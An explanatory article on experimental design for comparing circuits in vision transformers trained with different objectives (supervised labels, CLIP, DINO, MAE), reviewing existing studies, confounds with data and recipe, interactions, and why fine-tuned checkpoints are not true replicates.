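# Designing a factorial vision transformer model zoo for comparing circuits across training objectives

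## What is a factorial model zoo, and what question about circuits would it answer?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Engineers train different ViTs on different tasks, such as predicting labels, matching images with captions, or filling in missing parts of an image. Each task, together with the loss that scores it, is a training objective. A model zoo is a set of trained models that researchers make or collect to study together. A zoo is factorial when its makers deliberately vary several properties of training in combination to separate their effects.

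A factorial model zoo would answer whether the training objective causes differences between circuits. Two ViTs might recognise the same cat by different internal routes, one relying mostly on the outline of the ears and the other on the texture of the fur. The training objective may have caused this difference, but the networks may also have had different training images, patch sizes or random initial weights. Examining the internals of these two networks cannot show which of these factors mattered.

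Inspecting the internals of vision transformers (ViTs) has become fairly easy. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit for doing this with more than 75 existing vision and video transformers, and adds some toy ViTs with one to four layers. This is a collected zoo, whose models come from many groups with many aims, and nobody chose them to differ in one property at a time. No public ViT zoo appears to cross the relevant properties deliberately, so a factorial zoo remains a proposal.

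### How a vision transformer turns an image into an answer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which applies an ordinary text transformer to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, flattens each patch's pixel values into a vector, and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to produce a token, a fixed-width vector that stands for the patch. A 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 of these tokens. The network adds a learned position embedding to each one to mark where its patch was in the image. It also puts an extra token, called CLS (for "class"), at the front. CLS starts out the same for every image and collects a summary of the whole image during the computation.

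The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve of them in the size known as ViT-Base. Each block has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens: several attention heads work in parallel, and each head computes, for every token, a set of weights over all the tokens and takes the weighted sum of their contents. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. Both parts add their result to the tokens instead of overwriting them:

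z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Here z is the set of tokens entering the block, and LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every head and MLP reads from it and adds its output to it. ViT-Base has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so its last CLS vector, before a final normalisation, is the starting value plus the contributions of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A researcher can remove one contribution and measure how the output changes, so claims about internal "routes" can be tested. These routes can span long or short distances across the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend to nearby patches.

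At the end, a small output layer computes the answer from the CLS token. Other ViTs average the patch tokens instead, which is called pooling. The backbone is the image transformer that researchers keep and study after training, without the parts used only for training.

### Four objectives for one backbone

In supervised classification, the network predicts one label for each image from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label.

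CLIP replaces the list with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The loss makes the vectors of each true pair in a batch more similar and those of false pairings less similar. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion false pairings per training step.

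DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), uses no text or labels. Two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's. The student also receives small crops that the teacher doesn't, so it has to predict from a small part of the image what the teacher computed from most of it.

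A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct missing parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed 75% of the patches, ran the backbone on the rest, and used a small decoder to rebuild the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the missing patches only, and the decoder is discarded after training.

It would be a little surprising if these four objectives produced identical circuits. The first three act on the backbone through one summary vector, the CLS token, whereas MAE needs useful detail in every visible patch token. CLIP favours features that captions tend to mention, and DINO favours features that stay constant across crops of an image. The best-known sign of a difference is that the CLS token's attention in DINO's last layer traces the outlines of objects, which Caron and colleagues saw much less clearly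 in supervised ViTs. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks made from DINO's attention matched the true object masks with a Jaccard similarity (overlap divided by union) of 45.9%, against 27.3% for a supervised ViT.

Caron and colleagues thought the outlines were common to self-supervised methods (those that train without labels), which would suggest that they depend more on the type of objective than on some detail of DINO. But an attention map only shows where a head draws information from, so we would need to study circuits to learn what the rest of the network does with that information.

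### What a circuit is

In this field, a feature is something inside a network that responds to a describable property of the image, such as a line at a certain angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Comparing models requires a slightly narrower definition: a circuit is a subset of a model's components or features, with their connections, that accounts for a chosen behaviour.

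The classic example is the curve detector in InceptionV1, an older image classifier that slides small filters across the picture and has no attention. Some of its units respond to curves of one orientation, and they take their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights on these connections are easy to interpret. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so at each point along the arc the later unit responds to a short piece running in the right direction. Pieces with the opposite orientation reduce its response. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version by hand from the core ideas of this circuit. The handmade units responded to test curves much as the learned ones did, which would have been unlikely if the account of the circuit were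 wrong.

Something very similar appears in a supervised ViT. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces it with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Colour-contrast features in the first layer combine into a line detector in the second, lines combine into a curve detector in the third, and curves and lines combine into a more elaborate curve detector in the fourth.

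Circuits for whole objects run through more layers and leave more room for alternative designs. The same paper follows a ViT as it classifies a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominate up to layer 5, features for round shapes appear at layer 6 and for round fruit at layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears at layer 9. Another network might reach the same label by detecting the stalk. Olah and colleagues describe how InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other and join only at the end. The network could instead have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout and still found many dogs.

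Models can differ in such ways without differing in accuracy. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the ViT in the residual replacement study used a graffiti feature to recognise freight cars. Switching off misleading features of this kind left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (0.849 before, 0.848 after), but the score for distinguishing real members of a class from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy can therefore respond differently to a graffitied wall.

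Olah and colleagues suspected that the same circuits form in every model. They had seen curve detectors in four architectures and some of the same low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but they called this evidence anecdotal. A more important gap here is that the networks varied in architecture and somewhat in data, but not in training objective. All of them were classifiers trained on labels, as was the ViT with the curve circuit.

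### Two factors, four models

In experimental design, a factor is a property that the experimenter varies on purpose, a level is one of its values, and a cell is one combination of levels. Suppose the factors are objective (CLIP or DINO) and training data (web images or ImageNet). Each has two levels, so there are four cells, with one model in each. Training CLIP on ImageNet would require captions, which this example assumes are available. In each model, a researcher switches off the features that respond to fur texture and records how much of the model's score for "cat" is lost. The numbers below are invented.

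| Cat score lost without fur features (invented numbers) | Web images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30% | 55% |
| DINO | 50% | 45% |
| Effect of the objective (DINO minus CLIP) | +20 points | −10 points |

The effect of the objective is the difference between DINO and CLIP within one column, where the data are the same. On web images, switching from CLIP to DINO increases the model's dependence on fur by 20 points, while on ImageNet it reduces it by 10. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, the two factors interact. Here the interaction is the difference between the two effects, −10 − 20 = −30 points. Averaging the effects instead gives +5 points, which would suggest that DINO relies slightly more on fur than CLIP. That conclusion has the wrong sign for ImageNet and misses most of the effect for web images.

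Now suppose that only two of the models exist, CLIP on web images and DINO on ImageNet. The original models differ in roughly this way, since Radford and colleagues collected their pairs from the internet and Caron and colleagues used ImageNet without its labels. The comparison gives 45 − 30 = +15 points. Because the objective and the data both changed, their effects are confounded, and these two models alone can't separate them. The +15 could be +20 from the objective followed by −5 from the data, or +25 from the data followed by −10 from the objective. Both sums are correct, and only the two missing cells would show that the objective's effect changes sign depending on the data.

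Reversals like this do occur in real models, at least in accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs of several sizes on ImageNet, on a larger version with 14 million images, and on JFT, an in-house Google collection of 303 million. After training on ImageNet, ViT-Large did worse than the smaller ViT-Base. With the larger version of ImageNet, the two were about equal, and the larger models showed their full benefit only with JFT. A researcher who used only ImageNet would have concluded that the extra size reduces accuracy. Whether circuits reverse in the same way is unknown.

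### The six factors

A design for comparing circuits should include six properties of training: objective, data source, patch size, scale (the size of the backbone), recipe and seed.

Recipe covers the training choices that remain once objective, data and size are fixed, such as the optimiser, schedule, regularisation and pooling. It is the factor most easily confused with the objective, because each objective tends to come with its own recipe. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, which learns by matching altered views of the same image, on one set of photographs. To judge fairly what captions add, it had to give both methods the same image augmentations, the random crops and colour changes applied to each picture during training. Recipe also includes the depth of the MAE decoder, which is discarded after pretraining. When He and colleagues deepened it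 from one block to eight, the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen backbone improved from 65.5% to 73.5%, though accuracy after retraining the whole backbone hardly changed (84.8% and 84.9%). A circuit that looks typical of masked reconstruction might therefore be partly due to the decoder's depth.

The number of combinations grows quickly when every factor is crossed. Four objectives and two levels each of data source, patch size, scale and recipe make 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. A zoo's makers can leave some of these out if they accept a little confounding of their choosing.

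That product excludes the seed, which is a replicate and not a treatment of interest. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Researchers repeat a cell with several seeds to learn how much a measurement varies when only the seed changes. Suppose three CLIP models trained on web images, differing only in seed, scored 22%, 30% and 38% in the fur test. With that much scatter and one model per cell, the 10-point effect on ImageNet could easily be due to chance, and even the 20-point effect on web images would need more models to support it.

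## Why can existing checkpoints not show what the objective does?

A checkpoint is the saved set of weights from one trained model. The table lists some base-sized ViT checkpoints that researchers often use to compare objectives. Most entries follow the list of 64 public vision models in Ciernik and colleagues (2025), *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*.

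| Checkpoint | Objective | Training data | Size of dataset | Patch size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | match images to captions | WIT-400M (web) | 400 million pairs | 16 |
| OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP | match images to captions | LAION-2B (web) | 2 billion pairs | 16 |
| SigLIP, a CLIP variant with another loss | match images to captions | WebLI (web) | billions of pairs | 16 |
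| DINO | match views of an image | ImageNet | 1.3 million images | 16 |
| DINOv2 | match views and predict masked patches | LVD-142M (curated) | 142 million images | 14 |
| MAE | reconstruct masked patches | ImageNet | 1.3 million images | 16 |
| AugReg | predict labels | ImageNet-21k | 14 million images | 16 |
| DeiT III | predict labels | ImageNet | 1.3 million images | 16 |

DINO, MAE and DeiT III come closest to a controlled comparison because they share training data and patch size and have nearly the same number of parameters. But each has its own training recipe, and there is no CLIP model trained on ImageNet to compare with them.

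The number of training samples, counting repeats, varies even more than dataset size. The OpenCLIP checkpoint was trained on 34 billion samples (the "s34b" in its full name), which would take about 26,000 passes through ImageNet. Input resolution also differs. The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 splits 224×224-pixel images into 256 patches, while DINOv2 models can take 518×518-pixel images, which gives 1,369 patches. Each checkpoint in the table comes from a single training run, so we cannot tell how much a different seed would have changed it.

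### Two comparisons of circuits in CLIP and DINO

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, compared circuits in CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT, all base-size models with 16-pixel patches. For each model they trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a sparse dictionary that reproduces the MLP outputs of many layers and whose weights give the connections between features. Two features can have a large connection weight but almost never be active together, so the researchers multiplied each weight by how often both features were active. They then added up the connections between each pair of layers.

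The three models had different patterns of connections. CLIP had dense connections among its deep layers and fairly weak ones in the middle. DINO's strong connections were between shallow and middle layers, where the features mostly concern colours and textures. The supervised model relied mainly on connections between adjacent layers, and it already had a feature for "cat" in layer 8. Chen and colleagues link these patterns to each model's known strengths, such as CLIP's ability to generalise and DINO's usefulness for labelling every pixel of an image. These links are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

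There is some evidence that the models use these connections. For 50 ImageNet classes, the researchers ablated the ten most important concepts in each class's circuit by replacing their activations with average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, the supervised model's from 0.70 to 0.44, and DINO's from 0.76 to 0.62. Ablating random concepts did little damage, and CLIP's accuracy rose to 0.66. The method therefore finds concepts that all three models use, but it seems to capture less of what DINO relies on.

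The paper attributes the patterns to the type of supervision. Several other explanations fit the same results:

- CLIP learned from captioned web images, and the other two models from ImageNet. Dense connections in deep layers might come from the wider range of things in CLIP's images.
- Each model has its own recipe. DINO's small crops, for example, may favour textures whatever the loss.
- There was one model per objective. The appendix gives the type and patch size of each model, but no exact checkpoints and no repeat seeds, so a second DINO might have looked more like the supervised model.
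- The researchers chose the CLT's dictionary size and sparsity on a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, then used the same settings for every model. These settings may suit CLIP better than DINO, which would also fit the weaker ablation result for DINO.
- CLTs reproduce MLPs and reflect attention only indirectly, as the authors acknowledge. If DINO does more of its work through attention, its graph will leave more out.

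The comparison between DINO and the supervised model is cleaner because both learned from ImageNet. Differences involving CLIP are the hardest to interpret, but they are probably the ones most readers care about.

A second study has similar problems. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, traced how models recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" from a picture of fire and a face. When an icon consisted mainly of a written word, CLIP used a distinct route from simple visual features to features for text. This route was much weaker in DINOv2. CLIP's training on captions is a natural explanation, because reading a word in a picture helps to match the picture to its caption. The training data could also explain the difference, since CLIP learned from DataComp, a large web collection, and DINOv2 from 142 million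 curated images, which may have contained fewer written words. Patch size also differed (32 pixels for CLIP and 14 for DINOv2), but this is a less likely cause, since DINOv2's smaller patches should make letters easier to read.

The two studies also seem to disagree about which layers matter most in CLIP. Chen and colleagues found its connections concentrated in deep layers, whereas Ding and colleagues found that the features contributing most to the output were in early and middle layers, with a sharp drop after layer 6. DINOv2 showed broadly the same trend. One study measured the strength of connections and the other measured what share of an output was attributed to features, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The studies also used different checkpoints and images, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

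### MAE does badly on one test and well on another

Object binding means representing which parts of an image belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for it with a probe, a small classifier that used a model's activations to predict whether two patches came from the same object. Always predicting "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs came from different objects.

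At its best layer, DINOv2-Large improved on this baseline by 17.6 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for the supervised ViT-L, 10.3 for CLIP and only 3.7 for MAE. MAE's accuracy of 76.3% was slightly below the 77.16% of a much cruder rule, which assigns two patches to the same object if their embeddings are closer than a threshold distance. The paper concludes that models acquire binding through specific pretraining objectives.

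Size can't explain DINOv2's lead, because even DINOv2-Small, with about 22 million parameters, gained 14.1 points, more than the supervised model gained with about 300 million. Data might explain it, since DINOv2 trained on over a hundred times as many images as MAE, and the study didn't train either method on the other's images. The gap between MAE and the supervised model is harder to attribute to data, since both trained on ImageNet photographs, but their training recipes differed.

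The test may also have favoured DINOv2. To give every model the same grid of patches, the researchers enlarged each image to DINOv2's resolution and, for CLIP, cut it into regions of 224×224 pixels. DINOv2 could therefore use the whole scene when it processed a patch, while CLIP could use only the region containing that patch. If an object extended beyond that region, CLIP had less information about which parts belonged together.

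MAE does much better in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which studies Gestalt principles, the rules by which people group parts of a picture into wholes. Its main test presents a photograph with two altered versions that keep the local textures but scramble the layout. The model has to pick the odd one out, and the researchers determine its choice by comparing the vectors from its final layer. MAE and CLIP models scored well above supervised ones, and some MAE models beat the human volunteers. DINOv2 did significantly worse than MAE and CLIP.

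MAE came last at binding but near the top at detecting scrambled layouts, while DINOv2 did well at binding and poorly at layouts. These results are compatible, because a model can represent the overall layout of an image without making it easy to decode which patches belong together. Neither study shows that one objective teaches models about objects and the other doesn't.

The training data differed in the Gestalt study too. According to its supplement, the supervised ViTs were trained on ImageNet-21k, the CLIP models on LAION-2B, the MAE models on data of ImageNet's scale, and DINOv2 on 142 million images. A larger dataset can't explain MAE's success, since MAE had the least data. The kind of images and the training recipe could still matter for the other models.

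Fine-tuning gives somewhat better evidence because it compares a network with an earlier version of itself, so the architecture and patch size stay the same. MAE and CLIP models scored lower on the layout test after researchers fine-tuned them to classify ImageNet. This drop suggests that classification training reduces sensitivity to layout, at least at the final layer. But fine-tuning also adds training time and a new recipe, and for CLIP it changes the data. Some of the layout information may also remain, since keeping only the strongest 20% of activations raised one fine-tuned model's score from 69.8 to 94.6.

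These studies establish differences between particular models, which is enough for some purposes. Someone who needs a backbone that separates overlapping animals can choose DINOv2-Large over MAE without knowing why it does better. The cause matters for predicting how a new model, such as an MAE trained on DINOv2's images, will behave.

### Why more checkpoints would not solve the problem

Researchers can try to separate the factors statistically by comparing many public models. Ciernik and colleagues made the largest attempt discussed here, with 64 models and 23 image datasets. For each dataset, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1, to measure how similarly each pair of models represents the images. They then correlated these scores between datasets to test whether pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. This correlation,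 which they call similarity consistency, averaged 0.756.

Consistency depended strongly on the objective. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between image-text and supervised models, while architecture and model size mattered less. The authors conclude that the objective is a main driver of consistency. They also warn that objective and data overlap heavily in their collection, which is clear from a count of the models in their list:

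| Number of models | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | Large (142 to 700 million images) | Very large (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Self-supervised | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Supervised | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the twelve cells are empty. No image-text model was trained on either version of ImageNet, every ImageNet-21k model is supervised, and only image-text models were trained on the very large datasets. The rows are also broad, and the self-supervised row includes both MAE and DINOv2, which scored at opposite ends of the binding test.

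One of two controls used six reference models: image-text, self-supervised and supervised versions of both ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-L. The self-supervised group still gave the most consistent similarities, whichever reference model it was compared with. This makes architecture and size unlikely explanations, but the training data still changed along with the objective.

The other control varied only the data. It used four convolutional architectures, each trained with labels on either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Pairs of Places365 models were more consistent than pairs of ImageNet models, so the kind of training images can change the measure that the authors attribute mainly to the objective.

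Regression can't repair the empty cells. Suppose a researcher has one measurement per model, such as its reliance on fur, and fits a model in which objective and data each add a fixed amount:

measurement = constant + effect of objective + effect of data

With three objectives and four classes of data, this equation has 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 unknowns, and the collection has six filled cells. The regression can match the six cell averages exactly, whatever their values, so a perfect fit cannot show whether the effects add up in this way.

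The estimates also depend on indirect comparisons. No image-text model in this collection was trained on the same class of data as a supervised model. To compare the two, the regression adds the gap between image-text and self-supervised models on large datasets to the gap between self-supervised and supervised models on ImageNet. This is correct only if the second gap would be the same on large datasets, and the collection has no supervised models trained on large datasets to test that.

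Suppose only three of the four models in the previous section's invented fur example exist. Without fur features, CLIP trained on web images loses 30% of its cat score, DINO trained on web images loses 50%, and DINO trained on ImageNet loses 45%. DINO's loss is 5 points lower with ImageNet than with web images, so the regression predicts a loss of 30 − 5 = 25% for CLIP trained on ImageNet. The true loss in the example was 55%. The 30-point error equals the interaction between objective and data.

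Adding an interaction term wouldn't help, because every value of that term fits the three existing models equally well. Training a hundred more CLIP models on web images would make the 30% more precise, but the prediction for CLIP on ImageNet would still be about 25%. Finding the 55% requires training CLIP on ImageNet.

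## What have studies found that retrained models on the same data?

Training models with different objectives on the same images rules out the images as an explanation for any difference between the models. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO this way, from scratch, for 20 passes through 10 million DataComp images, with captions for CLIP only. Both models were base-size ViTs with 16-pixel patches, trained with the same optimiser, learning rate and schedule.

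The researchers then froze each backbone and trained a linear classifier on its output, which is called linear probing. They ran the same test on the official checkpoints, which differ in their training data and in many other ways. Each gap in this table is one score subtracted from another.

| Linear probe accuracy (%) | Official CLIP | Official DINO | Gap | Retrained CLIP | Retrained DINO | Gap |
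|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | +3.4 | 65.8 | 66.4 | −0.6 |
| Flowers | 89.7 | 83.2 | +6.5 | 78.7 | 80.7 | −2.0 |
| Birds (CUB) | 74.9 | 71.0 | +3.9 | 52.3 | 43.0 | +9.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 80.8 | 61.2 | +19.6 | 74.7 | 54.1 | +20.6 |

CLIP's large lead on car models hardly changed, so the captions probably cause it, perhaps because web captions often name the make of a car. Its lead on ImageNet disappeared, and its lead on flowers became a small deficit. Comparing only the official checkpoints would therefore have been misleading about flowers, though not about cars. The paper concludes that language supervision helps to distinguish similar categories, but this seems too general, since flower species are also similar categories.

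The retrained models differed from the official ones in training length as well as in training images. They processed 200 million images, counting repeats, compared with 12.8 billion for the official CLIP and 384 million for the official DINO. CLIP's much shorter training may therefore explain some of its lost lead.

The two retrained models are also not fully matched. Liu and colleagues report neither the batch size nor the augmentations, and DINO's loss requires altered crops of each image while CLIP's doesn't. Differences in augmentation could matter a lot. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* found that giving CLIP its usual resizing and cropping instead of stronger augmentations lowered its average accuracy on new datasets by 10%.

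The paper also doesn't report any repeated seeds. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much accuracy might vary between seeds. Five of its supervised ViTs differed only in seed, and their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 71.4%. If CLIP and DINO vary about as much, the gaps on ImageNet and flowers could be due to chance, but the 20-point gap on cars almost certainly isn't.

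### Do captions teach a model to read?

CLIP had a stronger route to written words than DINOv2, which could be due to its captions or its training images. Models retrained on the same data provide some evidence that the captions were responsible.

Liu and colleagues connected each backbone to a language model, Vicuna-7B, and tested the combined system on multiple-choice questions about images from 20 datasets. On questions that required reading text in the image, the system scored 47.5% with CLIP and 40.0% with DINO. On the other types of question, the two scored within half a point of each other.

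But the size of the reading gap depends on the language model. With Qwen2-7B in place of Vicuna, the gap shrank to 3.8 points, and a gap of 3.9 points appeared on general questions, where there had been none. These scores reflect the backbone and the language model together, so we can't attribute the full 7.5 points to the backbone.

A more direct test used images that each showed a single letter or digit. The average similarity between the vectors of two such images was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the characters better. For images of grids, dots and other patterns, the average was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. The paper takes this as confirmation that DINO is more sensitive to low-level structure, but a difference of 0.019 between one CLIP model and one DINO model is weak support.

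The training images also affect how well a model reads text in images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE on two billion web images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of OpenAI's method for collecting CLIP's data. They also trained DINOv2 on subsets of these images with more text. This table gives the average score on four text and chart benchmarks for models with two billion parameters. Each model processed two billion images, counting repeats.

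| Objective | Training images | Text and chart score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | all | 36.1 |
| DINOv2 | all | 26.8 |
| DINOv2 | only images that contain text (50.3%) | 33.2 |
| DINOv2 | only charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 40.4 |

Trained on the filtered images without captions, DINOv2 overtook CLIP, so captions aren't necessary for learning to read, at least at this size. But when both were trained on the same images, CLIP was 9.3 points ahead, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that captions help. Fan and colleagues didn't train CLIP on the filtered images, which might have improved it too, so we can't tell whether captions still help when most of the images contain text.

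### The effect of the objective changes with model size

Fan and colleagues trained models with each objective at several sizes, from one to seven billion parameters. They then froze the backbones, connected each one to the same language model, and averaged its scores on 16 visual question-answering benchmarks.

| Average score | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion | 5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
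| CLIP | 52.3 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | 49.0 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| MAE | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 51.5 | not trained |
| DINOv2 minus CLIP | −3.3 | −2.3 | −1.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

CLIP levelled off at around three billion parameters while DINOv2 kept improving, which is an interaction between objective and scale. Researchers who tested only one-billion-parameter models would have concluded that captions help, but if they had tested only seven-billion-parameter models, they would have concluded that captions make little difference or do slight harm.

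The table has one model per cell, and CLIP's scores go up and down by as much as 0.7 points between neighbouring sizes. DINOv2's lead at five billion parameters is much smaller than that, so the exact size at which it overtakes CLIP is uncertain. The difference in trend is much clearer, since DINOv2 gained 4.9 points across the full range of sizes and CLIP gained 0.7.

DINOv2's improvement with size depended on the data. When Fan and colleagues trained it on ImageNet instead, the average score stayed between 46.0 and 46.4 as the model grew from one to five billion parameters. The ImageNet models also processed fewer images (about 384 million), so shorter training may have contributed to the lack of improvement. The study has no CLIP model trained on ImageNet for comparison.

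MAE and DINOv2 both learn without captions, but MAE scored higher than DINOv2 on text and charts at every size and lower on average from two billion parameters upwards. This is another reason not to treat "self-supervised" as one level of the objective factor.

The study controls the data well but the training recipe less well. Each objective kept its standard recipe, with batches of 3,072 images for DINOv2, 4,096 for MAE and 32,768 for CLIP. Training on two billion images therefore meant about 650,000 weight updates for DINOv2 and about 61,000 for CLIP. Each recipe also stayed the same across model sizes, apart from changes to stop the larger MAE models from diverging. This is a sensible way to avoid confounding recipe with size, but CLIP may have levelled off partly because its recipe suits smaller models.

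Circuits are also harder to compare layer by layer because the one-billion-parameter model has 40 blocks and the two-billion-parameter model has 24. Layer 20 is halfway through the first network and near the end of the second.

These trends also may not hold at the smaller sizes that most interpretability researchers use. If they did, CLIP's lead would be even larger in ViT-Base, which has about 86 million parameters. Yet Liu and colleagues' two models with Vicuna had nearly equal average scores (41.4 for CLIP and 40.7 for DINO). The benchmarks, data and length of training all differed, so these results don't contradict each other, but they don't support a simple rule about size.

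### The same images can come with different captions

Even when CLIP and DINO are trained on the same images, their training data differ because CLIP also uses the captions, which DINO ignores. Of the studies here, *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* examines this problem most carefully, although it dates from 2022 and used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, instead of a ViT.

The researchers chose SimCLR as the image-only method because its loss has nearly the same form as CLIP's, with a second altered version of the image in place of the caption. They then matched the images, augmentations and image network, and tuned the hyperparameters of both methods. Some differences remained. For instance, CLIP needs a separate network for text and had half as many false pairings per batch as SimCLR.

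One study first trained CLIP and SimCLR on COCO, a set of about 120,000 photographs, each with five descriptive captions written by paid annotators. With one caption per image, CLIP reached an average accuracy of 57.5% on other datasets, compared with 56.0% for SimCLR. When CLIP received a randomly chosen caption from the five each time, it reached 61.3%. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because SimCLR always sees fresh alterations of an image, and it raises the benefit of captions from 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points.

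The result reversed on 100,000 images from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs with the titles their owners gave them:

| Training on 100,000 YFCC images | Average accuracy on other datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 55.5 |
| CLIP, original titles | 34.7 |
| CLIP, one machine-written caption per image | 54.8 |
| CLIP, five machine-written captions per image | 58.8 |

With the original titles, CLIP was 20.8 points worse than SimCLR. Better captions for the same photographs, generated by the captioning model BLIP, removed almost all of this gap, and with five captions per image CLIP beat SimCLR. BLIP had been trained on other image-caption pairs, so its captions added some information from outside the 100,000 images. CLIP also beat SimCLR when given more data, scoring 58.8% to SimCLR's 55.4% with 500,000 images and the original titles.

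With the images fixed, the effect of captions can thus range from strongly negative to clearly positive. Anyone building a zoo has to specify the captions as precisely as the images, or the CLIP cells will combine the effect of the objective with the effect of caption quality. The paper's margins of error, about 0.2 points, come from bootstrapping, which resamples existing results, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

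Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, crossed objective and data, though both objectives used captions. They trained CLIP and DeFILIP, a variant with several extra loss terms, on each of two 15-million-pair selections from YFCC, the second with cleaner captions. All four models were ViT-B/32s, and the score is accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labels.

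| ImageNet accuracy (%) | First selection | Second selection |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| DeFILIP | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Effect of the objective | +10.3 | +12.2 |

This is a complete two-by-two design, like the fur example, and the objective has a similar effect in both columns. The interaction is 1.9 points, but it almost disappears when expressed as a ratio, because DeFILIP improved on CLIP by 39% with the first selection and 37% with the second. Whether two factors interact can therefore depend on the scale of measurement, so a zoo's makers should choose the scale before they see the results.

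Cui and colleagues also found a large interaction between objective and architecture. FILIP, a variant of CLIP that compares individual image patches with individual words, scored 6.7 points higher than CLIP when both used a ViT, but 15.9 points lower when both used ResNet-50. They suggest that the loss needs image features that don't overlap, which a convolutional network can't provide, or that ResNet-50 needed more tuning. Either way, the SimCLR results on ResNet-50 may not apply to ViTs.

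### Why fine-tuned models do not count as repeats

Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per cell. Falk and colleagues released a structured zoo of 250 small ViTs with 16-pixel patches, but it replicates pretraining less than its size suggests. They pretrained only ten of the models, all on ImageNet, seven with labels and three with SimCLR. They made the other 240 by fine-tuning each of the ten in 24 ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The 24 versions cover every combination of two output layers, two optimisers, three learning rates and two seeds for the new output layer.

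Even the ten pretrained models include fewer repeats than their number suggests. Two of the seven supervised runs share a seed and differ in batch size, so there are six distinct seeds and only five runs that differ only in seed. The objective is also confounded with batch size, because limits on computing power led to batches of 256 or 512 images for the supervised runs and 96 or 128 for the SimCLR runs.

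Fine-tuned models can't make up for this, because all 24 children of a pretrained model start from the same weights. If the parent happened to develop an unusual way of detecting fur, its children would probably inherit it. Suppose a researcher measures reliance on fur in P pretrained parents with F fine-tuned children each. If the parents vary with standard deviation σₚ and the children of one parent with standard deviation σ_f, the variance of the group's average is

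σₚ² / P + σ_f² / (P × F)

Additional children reduce only the second term. For example, with three SimCLR parents, 24 children each, and hypothetical standard deviations of 8 points between parents and 2 between siblings, the standard error is 4.6 points, and it would still be 4.6 with a thousand children per parent. A researcher who treated the 72 children as independent would wrongly calculate a standard error of about 1 point.

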